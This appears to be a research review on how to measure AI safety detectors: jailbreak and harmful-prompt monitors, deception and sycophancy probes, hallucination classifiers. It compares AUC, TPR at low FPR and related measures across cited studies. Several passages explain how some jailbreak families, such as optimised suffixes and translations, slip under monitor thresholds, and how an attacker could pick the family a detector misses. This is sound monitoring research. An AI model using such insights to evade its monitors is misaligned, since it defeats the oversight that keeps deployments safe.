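The SAA prompts seem to have bunched together because of the form of the attack rather than its content. The prompts in this test all made the same underlying request, but when Tehabsim and colleagues built 850 new prompts with different requests and the same type of suffix, MTK caught 11.2% of them at the stricter threshold, almost the same share as before. When they removed the suffixes, it caught 93.5%.

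Exact ties at the top of the scale cause a related problem. A prompted monitor might rate text from 0 to 10 and score 70% of positives and 3% of negatives at 10. No threshold gives it an FPR between 0 and 3%, but evaluation code may still report a TPR at 1% FPR. If the code draws a straight line between the two available points, it will report 23%, the result of flagging a third of the examples scored 10 at random. If it goes through the tied examples one at a time, it will report 70% when the positives are sorted first and 0% when the negatives are. Provost and Fawcett warn about this in a footnote, and their algorithm counts all the examples with the same score before it adds a point to the curve.

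Classifiers with continuous scores can have the same problem if their scores are converted to probabilities and rounded, because many different scores then become 1.000. Keeping the unrounded scores preserves the order of the highest-scoring examples, which the operator needs at a strict threshold. If a language model only answers "10", there is no finer score to recover, but the probability it assigns to that answer may work as a substitute.

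### Poor ranking or a poor tail?

Tehabsim and colleagues distinguish two failures that can lead to a TPR near zero at the chosen threshold. In a ranking failure, the detector doesn't distinguish the attacks from harmless prompts. A linear probe on Llama-3 had an AUC of 0.586 for SAA and caught none of it with a 5% budget. In an operating-point failure, the attacks score higher than most harmless prompts but not higher than the few that determine the threshold. MTK on the same model had an AUC of 0.918 for SAA and caught 0.2%, or one prompt in 500.

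The two detectors are equally ineffective at their current thresholds, but the TPRs alone don't show that one may be easier to fix. The probe would need to learn something new about these attacks, and no reasonable change in the number of false alarms allowed would help it. An operating-point failure may need only a smaller change, such as allowing slightly more false alarms, exempting one recognisable type of false alarm, or adding a second stage that examines everything above a lower threshold. For MTK on Llama-2, going from 27 false alarms to 38 would be enough, at least on that sample of harmless prompts. Whether about 40% more false alarms is acceptable depends on the operator, and an attack family whose scores bunch just below one threshold could bunch below the next one after a small change to the suffix.

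The AUC is useful for this diagnosis if the evaluator calculates it separately for each kind of attack. The specialist above would have an AUC of 1 on one kind and 0.5 on the others, a ranking failure that its overall AUC would partly hide.

### When the two measures agree

If one detector's ROC curve lies on or above another's at every FPR, which Sameni calls global dominance, its AUC is at least as high too, so AUC and TPR at a fixed FPR cannot conflict. When both detectors run at the same FPR, the dominant one also has at least as high a precision, whatever the base rate. In the binormal model, the ROC curves of two detectors with the same c never cross, and the detector with the larger a dominates. If their values of c differ, the curves always cross somewhere, though possibly at an FPR so close to 0 or 1 that the crossing would go unnoticed.

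The detector with the higher AUC can therefore have the lower TPR only if the curves cross, but a crossing doesn't guarantee this. A and B cross at 6%, and A is ahead on both measures for an operator with a 10% budget. In practice, it matters whether the curves cross to the right of the operator's budget, where most of the area is.

Dominance seems to be uncommon among trained classifiers. Provost and Fawcett looked at Bradley's results for six learning algorithms on six medical datasets and found no dataset on which one algorithm dominated the rest. In their own work with Ron Kohavi, one algorithm clearly dominated on one of ten datasets. These counts probably overstate how often any two detectors' curves cross, because a dominant algorithm had to beat every rival everywhere, and random variation in a small test set can make two curves cross when the true ones do not. An operator also needs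 one detector to be ahead only at the budgets they might use. If those run from 0.1% to 2%, a crossing at 30% doesn't matter.

Even a classifier that dominates on the whole test set can do worse on a particular subgroup, as Sameni points out. Suppose one detector catches 90% of one jailbreak family and 20% of another at 1% FPR, while its rival catches 50% of each. With equal numbers of both families, the first detector catches 55% overall and its rival 50%, and the first could lead at every other FPR as well. But an attacker who knew these rates would use the second family, which the first detector catches only 20% of the time.

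## Where have the two measures disagreed in tests of safety detectors?

Tehabsim and colleagues tested four jailbreak detectors that use a model's internals, with a perplexity filter for comparison, on four open-weight chat models (Llama-2, Llama-3, Mistral and Vicuna). They set the thresholds on about 1,000 harmless prompts from ToxicChat, a collection of real user messages to a chatbot, and measured false positives on another 500. At the stricter threshold on Llama-3, the detector with the highest AUC caught less than half as many attacks as one with a lower AUC.

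| Detector on Llama-3 | AUC | TPR, 1% budget | TPR, 5% budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 0.962 | 17.4% | 74.2% |
| GradSafe | 0.947 | 20.0% | 64.6% |
| Linear probe | 0.938 | 41.6% | 68.3% |
| Perplexity filter | 0.595 | 16.0% | 23.3% |
| HiddenDetect | 0.591 | 1.2% | 8.5% |

Each figure is an average over twelve jailbreak families, weighted equally, so a family with 19 prompts counts as much as one with 500. GradSafe compares a prompt's gradients in the model with those of known safe and unsafe prompts. MTK and the linear probe, a logistic regression, use the same 1,600 reference prompts, half of them malicious.

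The top three detectors by AUC rank in reverse order at the 1% budget, but MTK leads again at 5%. Under the 5% budget, MTK and the linear probe each flagged only about 3% of the harmless test prompts, so their average curves cross somewhere below that rate.

One per cent of the 500 harmless prompts is five. MTK flagged three harmless prompts and the linear probe flagged two, so the probe's better result did not come from raising more alarms. But the comparison depends on so few harmless prompts that it could change with a different sample.

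### What lies behind the reversal on Llama-3

MTK's higher AUC comes from a single family of attacks, SAA, which uses machine-optimised suffixes. MTK has a much higher AUC than the probe on SAA prompts, but it doesn't rank them high enough to catch any at the 1% budget, and the probe catches none either. Over the other eleven families, both detectors have an average AUC of about 0.97, with the probe very slightly ahead. At the 1% budget, the TPR over those eleven families is about 19% for MTK and 45% for the probe. At the 5% budget, it is about 81% for MTK and 75% for the probe.

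MTK's AUC may also overstate how well it usually performs. Its developers released it with a fixed random seed for each model, and on Llama-3 that seed gave the highest average AUC of the 50 seeds Tehabsim and colleagues tried. MTK's lead of 0.024 might disappear with a more typical draw of reference prompts.

The reversal on Mistral is harder to dismiss. MTK has an AUC of 0.943 and the linear probe 0.881, and SAA accounts for almost none of that gap. At the 1% budget, the probe catches 28.6% of attacks with four false alarms, while MTK catches 16.0% with three. At the 5% budget, MTK catches 60.8% and the probe 50.6%.

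On Vicuna, HiddenDetect has the highest AUC, 0.930 to MTK's 0.912, but MTK catches more at the 1% budget, 36.9% to 26.8%. This isn't a fair comparison, so it doesn't establish another reversal. MTK raised ten false alarms (an FPR of 2.0%) and HiddenDetect three (0.6%), and HiddenDetect might have caught as much as MTK or more with a threshold that allowed it ten. At the 5% budget, the false alarm counts are closer, 21 and 18, and MTK's lead is smaller, 55.4% to 52.9%.

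On Llama-2, AUC and the detection rates at both budgets rank the four internal detectors in the same order, with the linear probe first, followed by GradSafe, MTK and HiddenDetect. The two measures disagree about the perplexity filter. Its AUC is only 0.574, but at the 1% budget it catches 17.1% of attacks, more than MTK (12.5%) or HiddenDetect (7.9%), whose AUCs are around 0.9. As on Llama-3, it catches every SAA attack, which alone adds 8.3 points to its average.

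Tehabsim and colleagues warn against using their table to rank detectors. They ported GradSafe to three of the models and adapted HiddenDetect, so poor results for either may reflect the adaptation. This is less of a concern for MTK, whose released code they ran, and for the linear probe, which they built for the study. They also tested only published attacks, with no attempt to evade the detector. Their TPR counts attack prompts whether or not those prompts would have obtained anything harmful. When they checked 40 answers that an automated grader had marked as harmful, only three met a stricter standard of actionable harm.

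### High AUC and almost no detection within one family

The two measures disagree most within single families of prompts. On Llama-3, MTK had an AUC of 0.918 for SAA prompts but caught only one in 500. For a family of persuasive rewrites on the same model, it had an AUC of 0.922 and a TPR of 40.5% at the 5% budget, though that family has only 37 prompts. On Mistral, MTK caught 10.8% of the prompts in one family with an AUC of 0.925, and 55.0% in another with an AUC of 0.918, with 500 prompts in each family.

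SAA is the most extreme of many cases. Tehabsim and colleagues looked for families of at least 50 prompts in which a detector had an AUC of 0.85 or more but caught under 20% of the prompts at the 5% budget. Eleven of the 16 combinations of detector and model had at least one such family. Without SAA, nine still did, and eight of those nine failed on a family based on translation.

These gaps are a problem for an operator even where the detector with the highest AUC is the best one available. At the 1% budget, no internal detector on any of the four models caught more than 41.6% of attacks on average.

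### When a 5% budget produces 12% to 27% false alarms

All these TPRs depend on setting the threshold with the right harmless prompts. Tehabsim and colleagues also set it on 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated set of instructions for language models, again allowing an FPR of at most 5%. When they applied those thresholds to ToxicChat, MTK's actual FPR ranged from 11.6% to 27.2% across models.

Dolly prompts scored lower than real users' messages, partly because both MTK and the linear probe use other Dolly prompts as examples of harmless text. Thresholds set on Dolly were therefore too low, and on WildChat they gave an FPR above the 5% budget in 19 of 20 combinations of detector and model. The small sample size does not explain the low thresholds, since MTK's realised FPR was lower with equally small samples of ToxicChat prompts.

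A threshold that is too low also makes detection look better. With the Dolly threshold, the linear probe on Llama-3 caught 88.0% of attacks but flagged 12.4% of harmless ToxicChat prompts. With the ToxicChat threshold, it caught 68.3% and flagged 3.0%. A paper that used the Dolly threshold without checking the FPR on real users' prompts could report 88% detection "at 5% FPR". If two papers set their thresholds on different kinds of harmless text, their TPRs may be of little use for comparing their detectors.

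### Does it help a classifier to reason first?

A language model can classify a text immediately or write out some reasoning first. *Reasoning's Razor* (Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues, 2026) compared these two modes on safety classification and on detecting hallucinations, which here means answers that the documents supplied to the model don't support. In both modes, the score is the probability the model gives to the label "unsafe" (or "fail") relative to the opposite label.

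In tests on nine datasets, reasoning raised the average accuracy of a Llama-3-8B model fine-tuned as a safety classifier from 76.9% to 80.6%. But its TPR at 1% FPR fell from 40.0% to 13.8%, and at 0.1% FPR it fell from 19.8% to 3.7%.

This conflict is between accuracy and TPR, while AUC agrees with TPR. The appendix gives an AUC of 0.884 without reasoning and 0.855 with it, so choosing by AUC would have selected the mode that catches more at 1% FPR. Accuracy is the share of examples classified correctly at one threshold, here a score of 0.5. At that threshold, the classifier with reasoning wrongly flagged 15.3% of safe texts, far above a 1% limit. Accuracy also depends on whether 0.5 is a good threshold for the classifier. On OpenAI's moderation dataset, the classifier without reasoning was less accurate, at 66.6% against 81.4%, although it ranked the examples better, with an AUC of 0.950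 against 0.921.

To see how reasoning affects the scores, Chegini and colleagues stopped it after each token and measured the probability that the model gave to "unsafe". In one false positive, a user asked for a script for a one-minute video about making money with AI tools. The probability rose from 9% to 99% as the model wrote about scams and vulnerable people. The average over all the false positives rose in much the same way and ended close to 100%.

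Scores with reasoning therefore cluster near 0 and 1. The clustering would do no harm if the examples stayed in the same order, but some harmless texts score near the top, level with or above real positives. Without reasoning, more of the mistaken scores stay in the middle of the range, so a strict threshold can separate them from the confident correct ones.

Averaging the scores from the modes with and without reasoning worked well for hallucination detection. With QwQ-32B, a model built for reasoning, the average caught 58.0% at 1% FPR, compared with 51.8% without reasoning and 39.2% with it. The average also matched the accuracy of the better mode. Results for safety were mixed. With Qwen-32B, the average caught 33.0%, less than the 36.1% caught without reasoning. Averaging also requires running the model twice.

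Chegini and colleagues also asked QwQ-32B to state its confidence as a number from 0 to 100. The stated numbers ranked the examples much as the token probabilities did, with a rank correlation of 0.86 without reasoning. But at 1% FPR, the model caught only 10.0% of unsafe texts using the stated numbers, and none on several datasets, compared with 30.6% using the token probabilities. The researchers attribute the lower detection rate to the coarseness of the stated numbers.

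### Averages that disagree when the datasets do not

The appendix also contains real conflicts between AUC and TPR. Chegini and colleagues report averages for nine models on safety and ten on hallucinations. In all 19 cases, TPR at 1% FPR is higher without reasoning, but in nine of them AUC is higher with reasoning. Two of those nine concern safety, where the AUCs differ by only 0.001 and 0.003. The other seven concern hallucinations, where the gaps in AUC are mostly larger.

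Some of these reversals come from averaging over datasets. Qwen-32B's results for hallucinations show how:

| Dataset | AUC without reasoning | AUC with | TPR at 1% FPR without | TPR with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | 0.924 | 0.921 | 63.2% | 34.6% |
| PubMedQA | 0.953 | 0.938 | 44.4% | 39.8% |
| RAGTruth | 0.860 | 0.801 | 13.1% | 8.1% |
| CovidQA | 0.951 | 0.969 | 58.8% | 74.4% |
| FinanceBench | 0.689 | 0.851 | 9.8% | 14.8% |
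| DROP | 0.636 | 0.807 | 3.6% | 4.4% |
| Weighted average | 0.889 | 0.906 | 51.0% | 32.6% |

AUC and TPR are both higher without reasoning on the first three of the six datasets, and both higher with reasoning on the other three. But averaged across the datasets, AUC is higher with reasoning and TPR is higher without it. Reasoning raises AUC by more than 0.16 on FinanceBench and DROP, where neither mode catches much, and this outweighs a loss of 0.003 on HaluEval, by far the largest dataset. Reasoning also lowers TPR on HaluEval by nearly 29 points, which dominates the TPR average.

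For traffic like CovidQA, reasoning is better on both measures, but an operator who saw only the bottom row of the table would conclude that the measures conflict and that reasoning is a mistake at strict thresholds. Even when the measures agree on the winner, their agreement may not be very reassuring, since an AUC difference of 0.003, as in the table, would normally be treated as a tie.

Averaging doesn't explain every disagreement between the two measures. On five of the six datasets, Lynx-8B, a model fine-tuned to detect hallucinations, has a higher AUC with reasoning but a higher TPR without it. On PubMedQA, its AUC is 0.888 with reasoning and 0.795 without, while its TPR is 20.6% with reasoning and 28.0% without.

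### Probes for deception, high stakes and sycophancy

*Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) reports both measures for a probe on Llama-3.3-70B. The probe separated honest from deceptive responses with AUCs between 0.96 and 0.999, and caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive ones at 1% FPR. The AUCs use honest responses as negatives, while the 1% FPR threshold comes from ordinary chat unrelated to deception. That threshold suits a monitor used mostly on ordinary chat, but the 1% FPR doesn't measure how often the probe would flag an honest answer from a model with a reason to lie.

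Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, studied probes on the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B and calculated both measures from honest and deceptive answers. They trained five kinds of probe on statements of fact, then tested them on a different kind of material. One test set, Roleplaying, has 371 scenarios that give the model a motive to lie, each with an honest and a deceptive answer. The best probe on this set had an AUC of 0.706 and a TPR of 7.8% at 1% FPR. They cite an AUC of 0.964 on the same set for the probe on the 70-billion-parameter model, and think model size is a plausible reason for the difference.

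On a pool of Roleplaying and a smaller set, the five probes had AUCs between 0.571 and 0.722 and TPRs between 1.8% and 7.5%. These low TPRs are consistent with the AUCs. A detector with normally distributed scores, equal spreads and an AUC of 0.722 would have a TPR of about 7% at 1% FPR. Both measures show weak detection, and the same probe, a logistic regression averaged over the tokens of the answer, ranks first on both. The pool has 398 honest answers, so the threshold allows only three false alarms.

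In the smaller set, every probe but one had an AUC above 0.95. Bajwa and Poesio did not report TPR at 1% FPR for this set because it contains only 27 honest answers, and they omitted the figure for any set with fewer than 100 negatives.

The same five probes were also tested on two other behaviours. For sycophancy, which here means agreeing with a user's false claim, one probe again ranks first on both measures on unfamiliar material. Its lead in AUC is small, at 0.879 against 0.861 for the runner-up. At 1% FPR, which allows five false alarms among 500 candid replies, it catches 20.0% of sycophantic replies and the runner-up catches 5.0%.

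For high-stakes conversations, the best probe depends on which measure is used. The probe that averages over tokens has the highest AUC, 0.774, and catches 5.1% of these conversations at 1% FPR. A probe that learns which tokens to weight has an AUC of 0.755 but catches 7.3%. The 95% intervals for the two AUCs overlap slightly, so it isn't clear that the first probe ranks better. On held-out examples of the same kind as the training data, all five high-stakes probes rank in the same order by AUC and TPR, and the probe that learns its weights comes first with an AUC of 0.996 and a TPR of 94.4%.

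### Where both measures choose the same detector

The broadest agreement comes from Sim and Park (2026), in *Geometry-Lite*, who tested probes for harmful prompts on nine language models with between 1.2 and 70 billion parameters. They used seven safety benchmarks and repeated everything with three random splits of the data. Five of their probes have results for both measures, averaged here over the nine models:

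| Probe | AUC | TPR at 1% FPR | At 3% FPR | At 5% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geometry-Lite | 0.955 | 40.9% | 64.3% | 75.0% |
| MultiLayer-Linear | 0.954 | 38.5% | 64.1% | 74.7% |
| TaT-Disp-LSTM | 0.945 | 35.8% | 56.7% | 69.4% |
| Best single layer | 0.941 | 34.1% | 56.4% | 68.7% |
| MultiLayer-DIM | 0.911 | 28.0% | 46.6% | 57.4% |

The order is the same in every column. The probes differ mainly in how they combine the model's layers. MultiLayer-Linear, for example, trains a linear probe on each layer and combines their scores, while Geometry-Lite condenses several scores per layer into 39 summary features. Since the probes all use the same activations and labelled training prompts, their score distributions may have similar shapes, which would make crossings less likely. MTK, GradSafe and a perplexity filter have much less in common.

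The two measures agree less for individual models. On Gemma-9B, MultiLayer-Linear has the highest AUC, but TaT-Disp-LSTM, which reads the changes from one layer to the next, has a slightly higher TPR at 1% FPR (39.6% vs. 38.5%). The TPRs of these two probes vary by about 4 and 7 points between splits, so the difference is too small to rank them.

Sim and Park also tested on a harder subset of three benchmarks that emphasise real users' messages and human labels. On this subset, MultiLayer-Linear has the highest average AUC of the five probes but the lowest TPR at 1% FPR. However, the five TPRs range only from 18.7% to 20.6%, and each varies by 6 to 9 points across models and splits. The gap is wider on Gemma-27B, where MultiLayer-Linear has an AUC of 0.895 and a TPR of 14.9%, while the best single-layer probe has an AUC of 0.888 and a TPR of 25.8%. This is stronger evidence of a disagreement,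 although it comes from only three splits.

In one experiment by Sim and Park, the choice of test data mattered more than the choice of measure. They built seven variants of Geometry-Lite from different combinations of its three ways of scoring a layer. They then trained the variants on six benchmarks and tested them on the seventh, holding out each of the three hard benchmarks in turn. The variants ranked in the same order by AUC and by TPR at 5% FPR. The simplest variant, which only compares a prompt's distance from the average safe prompt and the average unsafe prompt, ranked first, with an AUC of 0.837 and a TPR of 37.5%. It had the lowest AUC of the seven on the ordinary test set, where training and test prompts come from the same benchmarks.

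### How common are reversals?

A rough count of disagreements across the four papers covers every pair of detectors that ran on the same test. The two measures disagree on a pair when one detector has the higher AUC and the other has the higher TPR at 1% FPR. Ties count as agreement.

| Test | Pairs | Reversals |
|---|---|---|
| Tehabsim and colleagues, four internal detectors on each of four models | 24 | 7 |
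| Chegini and colleagues, safety, with and without reasoning | 81 | 20 |
| Chegini and colleagues, hallucinations, with and without reasoning | 60 | 18 |
| Bajwa and Poesio, five probes on unfamiliar material | 30 | 8 |
| Sim and Park, five probes on each of nine models | 90 | 19 |

Between 21% and 30% of pairs reverse in every row. If AUC were unrelated to detection at 1% FPR, about half would. AUC is therefore informative, but choosing between two detectors by AUC gives the wrong one roughly one time in four.

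Many of these reversals are probably noise. Two detectors that perform equally well will appear to reverse about half the time, and several papers compare closely related detectors on only a few hundred negative examples. In Sim and Park's tests, no reversal involves a gap in AUC of more than 0.04, and 14 of the 19 involve gaps of 0.013 or less. A larger gap makes a reversal less likely but doesn't rule one out, as MTK's lead of 0.062 over the linear probe on Mistral shows. Noise can also hide real reversals, so the true share could be higher or lower than a quarter.

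Among the 24 pairs of internal detectors in Tehabsim and colleagues' study, reversals fall from seven at the 1% budget to three at the looser 5% budget. An operator choosing one detector cares more about which one ranks first than about how every pair compares. In the same study, different detectors rank first by AUC and by TPR on three of the four models at the 1% budget, including the doubtful case of Vicuna, and on only one model at the 5% budget. In Sim and Park's tests at 1% FPR, the same detector ranks first on both measures for seven of nine models.

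Four papers are too few to estimate how often the two measures disagree in general, and they are not a random sample. Tehabsim et al. and Chegini et al. both set out to show that average measures hide failures at low FPRs, and the count necessarily excludes papers that report only an AUC.

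## Which measure should detectors be compared on?

An operator with a fixed limit on the false-positive rate (FPR) can compare detectors by their true-positive rates at that limit. Detector A has a higher AUC than detector B, but their ROC curves cross at an FPR of about 6%, and B catches more positives at any lower FPR. At 0.01% FPR, B catches 26% of positives and A catches 0.5%. Researchers have proposed several other measures for people who have no single limit, or who want a number that reflects more than one threshold. Some of these measures rank A higher, and others rank B higher.

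### TPR at a fixed FPR

Privacy researchers made TPR at low FPR a standard measure before AI safety researchers took it up. They used it for membership inference attacks, which try to determine whether a particular example was in a model's training data. Such an attack works like a detector because it scores each example, and the positives are the examples the model was trained on. *On the Difficulty of Membership Inference Attacks* recommended that papers report FPRs alongside accuracy, as researchers in intrusion detection do. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, went further and argued for judging attacks by their TPR at very low FPRs.

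The paper begins with two imaginary attacks. One gives the right answer for a known 0.1% of users and guesses for everyone else. The other is right 50.05% of the time for any user. Both have the same average accuracy, but the first seriously breaches some people's privacy and the second is practically useless. The breach barely raises AUC. An attack that ranks 0.1% of members above every non-member and orders the rest at random has an AUC of 0.5005 (the paper gives about 0.51).

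A real attack had the opposite fault. It classifies an example as training data if the model's loss, a measure of its error, is low on that example. Carlini and colleagues tested it on an image classifier, using the 25,000 images the classifier was trained on and 25,000 others, and it was right 60% of the time. But of the 1% of images with the lowest losses, its most confident predictions of membership, only 48% were in the training set. The 1% with the highest losses were all outside the training set, so the attack was good at recognising non-members. Its TPR was no better than chance at any FPR below 20%, and was zero at 0.1% FPR.

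Later papers adopted the measure. *Membership Inference Attacks against Language Models via Neighbourhood Comparison* (2023) reports TPRs at 1%, 0.1% and 0.01% FPR. On news articles, the same loss-based attack caught 3.5% of members at 1% FPR, better than chance, but only 0.1% at 0.1% FPR, which is no better than chance. The paper's own attack caught 1.73% at 0.1% FPR. *Membership Inference Attacks on Sequence Models* (2025) describes TPR at low FPR as the usual way to assess these attacks, but says researchers often lack the resources to train enough models to estimate it well.

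A researcher with a background in differential privacy, a mathematical approach to protecting personal data, brought the proposal to alignment research in a forum post. Anthropic had published classifiers, mostly with AUCs around 99%, for detecting sleeper agents, which are models that behave normally until a trigger sets off bad behaviour. Readers could estimate the TPR at 1% FPR from Anthropic's plots, but not at 0.1%, so anyone with a new classifier would have had trouble showing that it was better. The post asked researchers to report TPRs at fixed low FPRs and to plot ROC curves on logarithmic axes. Someone replied with both for the sleeper-agent classifiers.

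The argument from privacy research applies only partly to safety detectors. False positives cause problems in both fields, but as Carlini and colleagues point out, misses are harmless to someone trying to extract training data. When a safety detector misses, an attack gets through. A detector that catches 0.1% of attacks would be almost worthless as a safeguard even if it raised no false alarms, although the same result would be impressive in membership inference. Safety researchers should therefore choose an FPR that an operator might use, even if their test set can support a lower one.

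The measure's main weakness is that it ignores the rest of the curve. B leads at 1% FPR, but A leads at 10%. When many positives have nearly the same score, a small change in FPR can also change the TPR greatly, as it did for MTK on Llama-2. Researchers who publish a detector have to guess their users' false-positive budgets, and 1% is largely a convention. Reporting the TPR at 10%, 1% and 0.1% FPR takes only two more columns, and for A and B it would show that the better choice depends on the budget.

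### ROC curves on a logarithmic axis

On an ordinary ROC plot, FPRs up to 1% take up one-hundredth of the width. A logarithmic axis gives every tenfold change in FPR the same width. If the axis runs from 0.01% to 100%, an FPR of 1% is in the middle. A and B cross about 70% of the way across, so B's lead fills most of the plot instead of a narrow strip at the left edge.

Carlini and colleagues also plot the TPR on a logarithmic scale, so a rise from 0.1% to 0.2% looks as large as a rise from 40% to 80%. This suits privacy attacks, which succeed even if they reliably identify only a few members of the training set. For a safety detector, a linear TPR axis is probably easier to read.

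Detectors can also be compared on the area under a curve with a logarithmic FPR axis, which Cunningham, Peng and colleagues used for their two-stage classifiers. Between 0.1% and 10% FPR, the average height of the curve is 0.37 for A and 0.59 for B. A logarithmic axis never reaches zero, so someone has to choose the lower limit. Moving it from 0.1% to 0.01% would give much more weight to FPRs that few test sets can measure.

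### Partial AUC

McClish (1989), in *Analyzing a Portion of the ROC Curve*, proposed measuring the area under the curve only across the range of FPRs that matters. Dividing this partial AUC by the width of the range gives the average TPR in that range. From 0 to 1% FPR, A's average TPR is about 0.18 and B's is about 0.50.

The raw area is awkward to compare between papers, because a perfect detector scores 0.01 over a range of 1% and 0.2 over a range of 20%. McClish's standardisation puts it on the same scale as the full AUC:

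standardised partial AUC = ½ × (1 + (area − minimum) ÷ (maximum − minimum))

The minimum is the area under the diagonal, which represents random scores, and the maximum is the area for a perfect detector. For a range from 0 to r, these are r²/2 and r, so with r = 0.01 they are 0.00005 and 0.01. A's area of about 0.0018 gives 0.59, and B's area of about 0.0050 gives 0.75.

These values can mislead someone who reads them like ordinary AUCs. Over this range, A catches on average about 36 times as many positives as random flagging would, yet its value of 0.59 looks barely better than chance. *pROC* (Robin, Turck and colleagues, 2011), which introduced software for ROC analysis, gives a medical case in which an area equal to 31% of the maximum became a standardised value of 63.7%. The average TPR is easier to interpret and ranks detectors in the same order.

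Partial AUC suits an operator whose FPR will vary within a known range. It suits an operator with a single threshold less well, because the average includes thresholds stricter than the one in use. A catches more than B at 10% FPR, but its average catch rate from 0 to 10% FPR is 64%, compared with 70% for B. B stays ahead on partial AUC until the range extends to about 18% FPR, three times the rate at which the curves cross. McClish's own example, which compared head scans read with and without the patient's history, had a similar discrepancy. *A new concordant partial AUC and partial c statistic for imbalanced data* reports that the two curves differed significantly at 10% FPR but not over the range from 0 to 10%.

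The choice of range can decide which test scores better. Robin and colleagues compared a neurological score with a blood marker for predicting which of 141 patients would recover poorly from a brain haemorrhage. At FPRs up to 10%, their partial areas were almost equal, at 3.1% and 3.0%. At TPRs above 90%, the neurological score had a partial area of 4.3% and the blood marker 1.4%. The statistical software maker MedCalc's guide *Partial Area Under the ROC Curve* warns against finding the part of the curve where the preferred test does best and then choosing that range.

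A limit on FPR alone doesn't exclude detectors that catch too little to be useful. *Two-Way Partial AUC and Its Properties* (Yang, Lu and colleagues, 2015) therefore sets a minimum TPR as well as a maximum FPR. The measure is the area under the curve that falls inside the rectangle formed by the two limits. With a minimum TPR of 50% and a maximum FPR of 5%, the area under A's curve covers about an eighth of the rectangle, and the area under B's covers 29%. A detector whose TPR never reaches 50% at an FPR of 5% or less scores zero.

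One compromise is to average TPR over the whole curve but give low FPRs more weight. Ayoobi, Shahriar and Mukherjee (2025) do this in *Beyond Easy Wins* for detectors of AI-written text, where a false positive may mean accusing an honest student of cheating. Their weight halves with every five-percentage-point increase in FPR. The weighted average TPR is about 0.65 for A and 0.71 for B, so B ranks above A, the reverse of their order by AUC. But only 13% of the weight falls below 1% FPR and about 1.4% below 0.1%, so the measure would be a poor guide for an operator who can accept an FPR of at most 0.1%.

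### Area under the precision-recall curve

A precision-recall curve plots precision against TPR, and the area under it is the average precision over all TPRs. Unlike AUC, this area depends on the base rate. A detector with random scores has an area equal to the base rate, so an area of 0.21 is poor on a balanced test set but very good when one example in 10,000 is positive.

*The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* (Saito and Rehmsmeier, 2015) recommends precision-recall curves when positives are rare. In the paper's example, a classifier has a TPR of 60% and an FPR of 40% on two sets of 20 examples. Its precision is 60% on the set with ten positives and 33% on the set with five, but the ROC plot shows the same point for both. Saito and Rehmsmeier worry that readers will take a good position on the ROC plot as a sign that most alarms will be correct.

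For A and B, the base rate even changes which detector has the larger area:

| Base rate | Precision-recall area, A | Precision-recall area, B |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| 1% | 0.19 | 0.54 |
| 0.01% | 0.002 | 0.21 |

The ROC curves are the same in every row. An evaluator who uses a balanced test set will therefore find A slightly ahead, even if B would do far better on the traffic both detectors are meant for. Saito and Rehmsmeier note that the test data should ideally have the same mix of classes as the population. When positives are very rare, however, the area depends on FPRs that are hard to measure. About nine-tenths of B's 0.21 in the bottom row comes from thresholds that flag fewer than one negative in 10,000.

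McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, dispute the common belief that precision-recall area is the better measure whenever positives are rare. They show how the two areas are related. Take each positive's score in turn as the threshold, and average over all the positives:

AUC = 1 − average of FPR

precision-recall area = 1 − (1 − base rate) × average of (FPR ÷ flag rate)

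The precision-recall area divides by the flag rate, which is the share of all examples, positive and negative, that the detector flags. This share is small at high thresholds, so false positives there count for more. Swapping a positive with the negative just above it raises the AUC by the same amount anywhere in the ranking, but it raises the precision-recall area more near the top. McDermott and colleagues conclude that the choice should depend on which mistakes do the most harm, and that the rarity of positives is not by itself a reason to prefer either area.

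The first stage of a two-stage system is a case in their favour. Positives are very rare there, but the operator may accept a 10% FPR because a stronger detector checks every alarm. A catches more positives than B at that rate, although B has a much larger precision-recall area. The precision-recall area's emphasis on the top of the ranking is appropriate for a detector that sends alarms straight to a few human reviewers.

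McDermott and colleagues also traced how the belief spread and found 424 papers that state it. Of these, 167 cite nothing for it, and another 135 cite only papers that do not make the claim. The paper cited most often argues that the precision-recall *curve* can be more informative than the ROC curve, which is a claim about what a reader can learn from a plot. Saito and Rehmsmeier's main argument also concerns what the plot shows, so it can be right even if the area under the curve is a poor basis for choosing between detectors.

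Selecting detectors by precision-recall area can also disadvantage groups in which positives are rare. In a simulation, McDermott and colleagues repeatedly adjusted a ranking to increase either AUC or precision-recall area. Positives made up 5% of one group and 1% of the other. Optimising for AUC improved the ranking within both groups. Optimising for precision-recall area favoured the group with more positives, and in the more realistic version of the simulation the other group's AUC fell. On four real datasets, the results were mixed where the groups had similar base rates, and the bias was clearer where the base rates differed more. A safety team might see the same bias between languages if most of the attacks in its data were in English.

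Carlini and colleagues avoid precision because the proportion of members in the population is usually unknown. Developers of safety detectors have a similar problem, since they may not know how common attacks are. But they can calculate precision at any operating point from the TPR, the FPR and an assumed base rate, so they can report it for several base rates without building a new test set for each.

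### Expected cost and net benefit

If the operator can put a cost on each kind of error, the average cost per example is

cost = b × (1 − TPR) × cost of a miss + (1 − b) × FPR × cost of a false alarm

where b is the base rate. Each detector should run at the threshold that makes its own cost lowest, so A and B may have different FPRs in a fair comparison.

Medical statisticians often use an equivalent quantity called net benefit, which counts the true positives and subtracts the false positives after converting them to the same unit:

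net benefit = true positives ÷ N − w × false positives ÷ N

Here N is the number of examples and w is the harm of a false alarm divided by the harm of a miss. Flagging nothing has a net benefit of zero. The table shows the net benefit per million requests when 100 of them are harmful.

| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| **A miss costs as much as 1,000 false alarms** | | |
| Best FPR | 2.6% | 0.9% |
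| TPR | 53% | 57% |
| Net benefit | 27 | 48 |
| **A miss costs as much as 10,000 false alarms** | | |
| Best FPR | 14% | 10% |
| TPR | 92% | 79% |
| Net benefit | 78 | 70 |

If a miss is given the lower weight, B is as useful as a detector that catches 48 of the 100 harmful requests and never raises a false alarm. At the higher weight, both detectors should flag far more requests, and A is better. They are equally good when a miss is considered as bad as about 3,800 false alarms.

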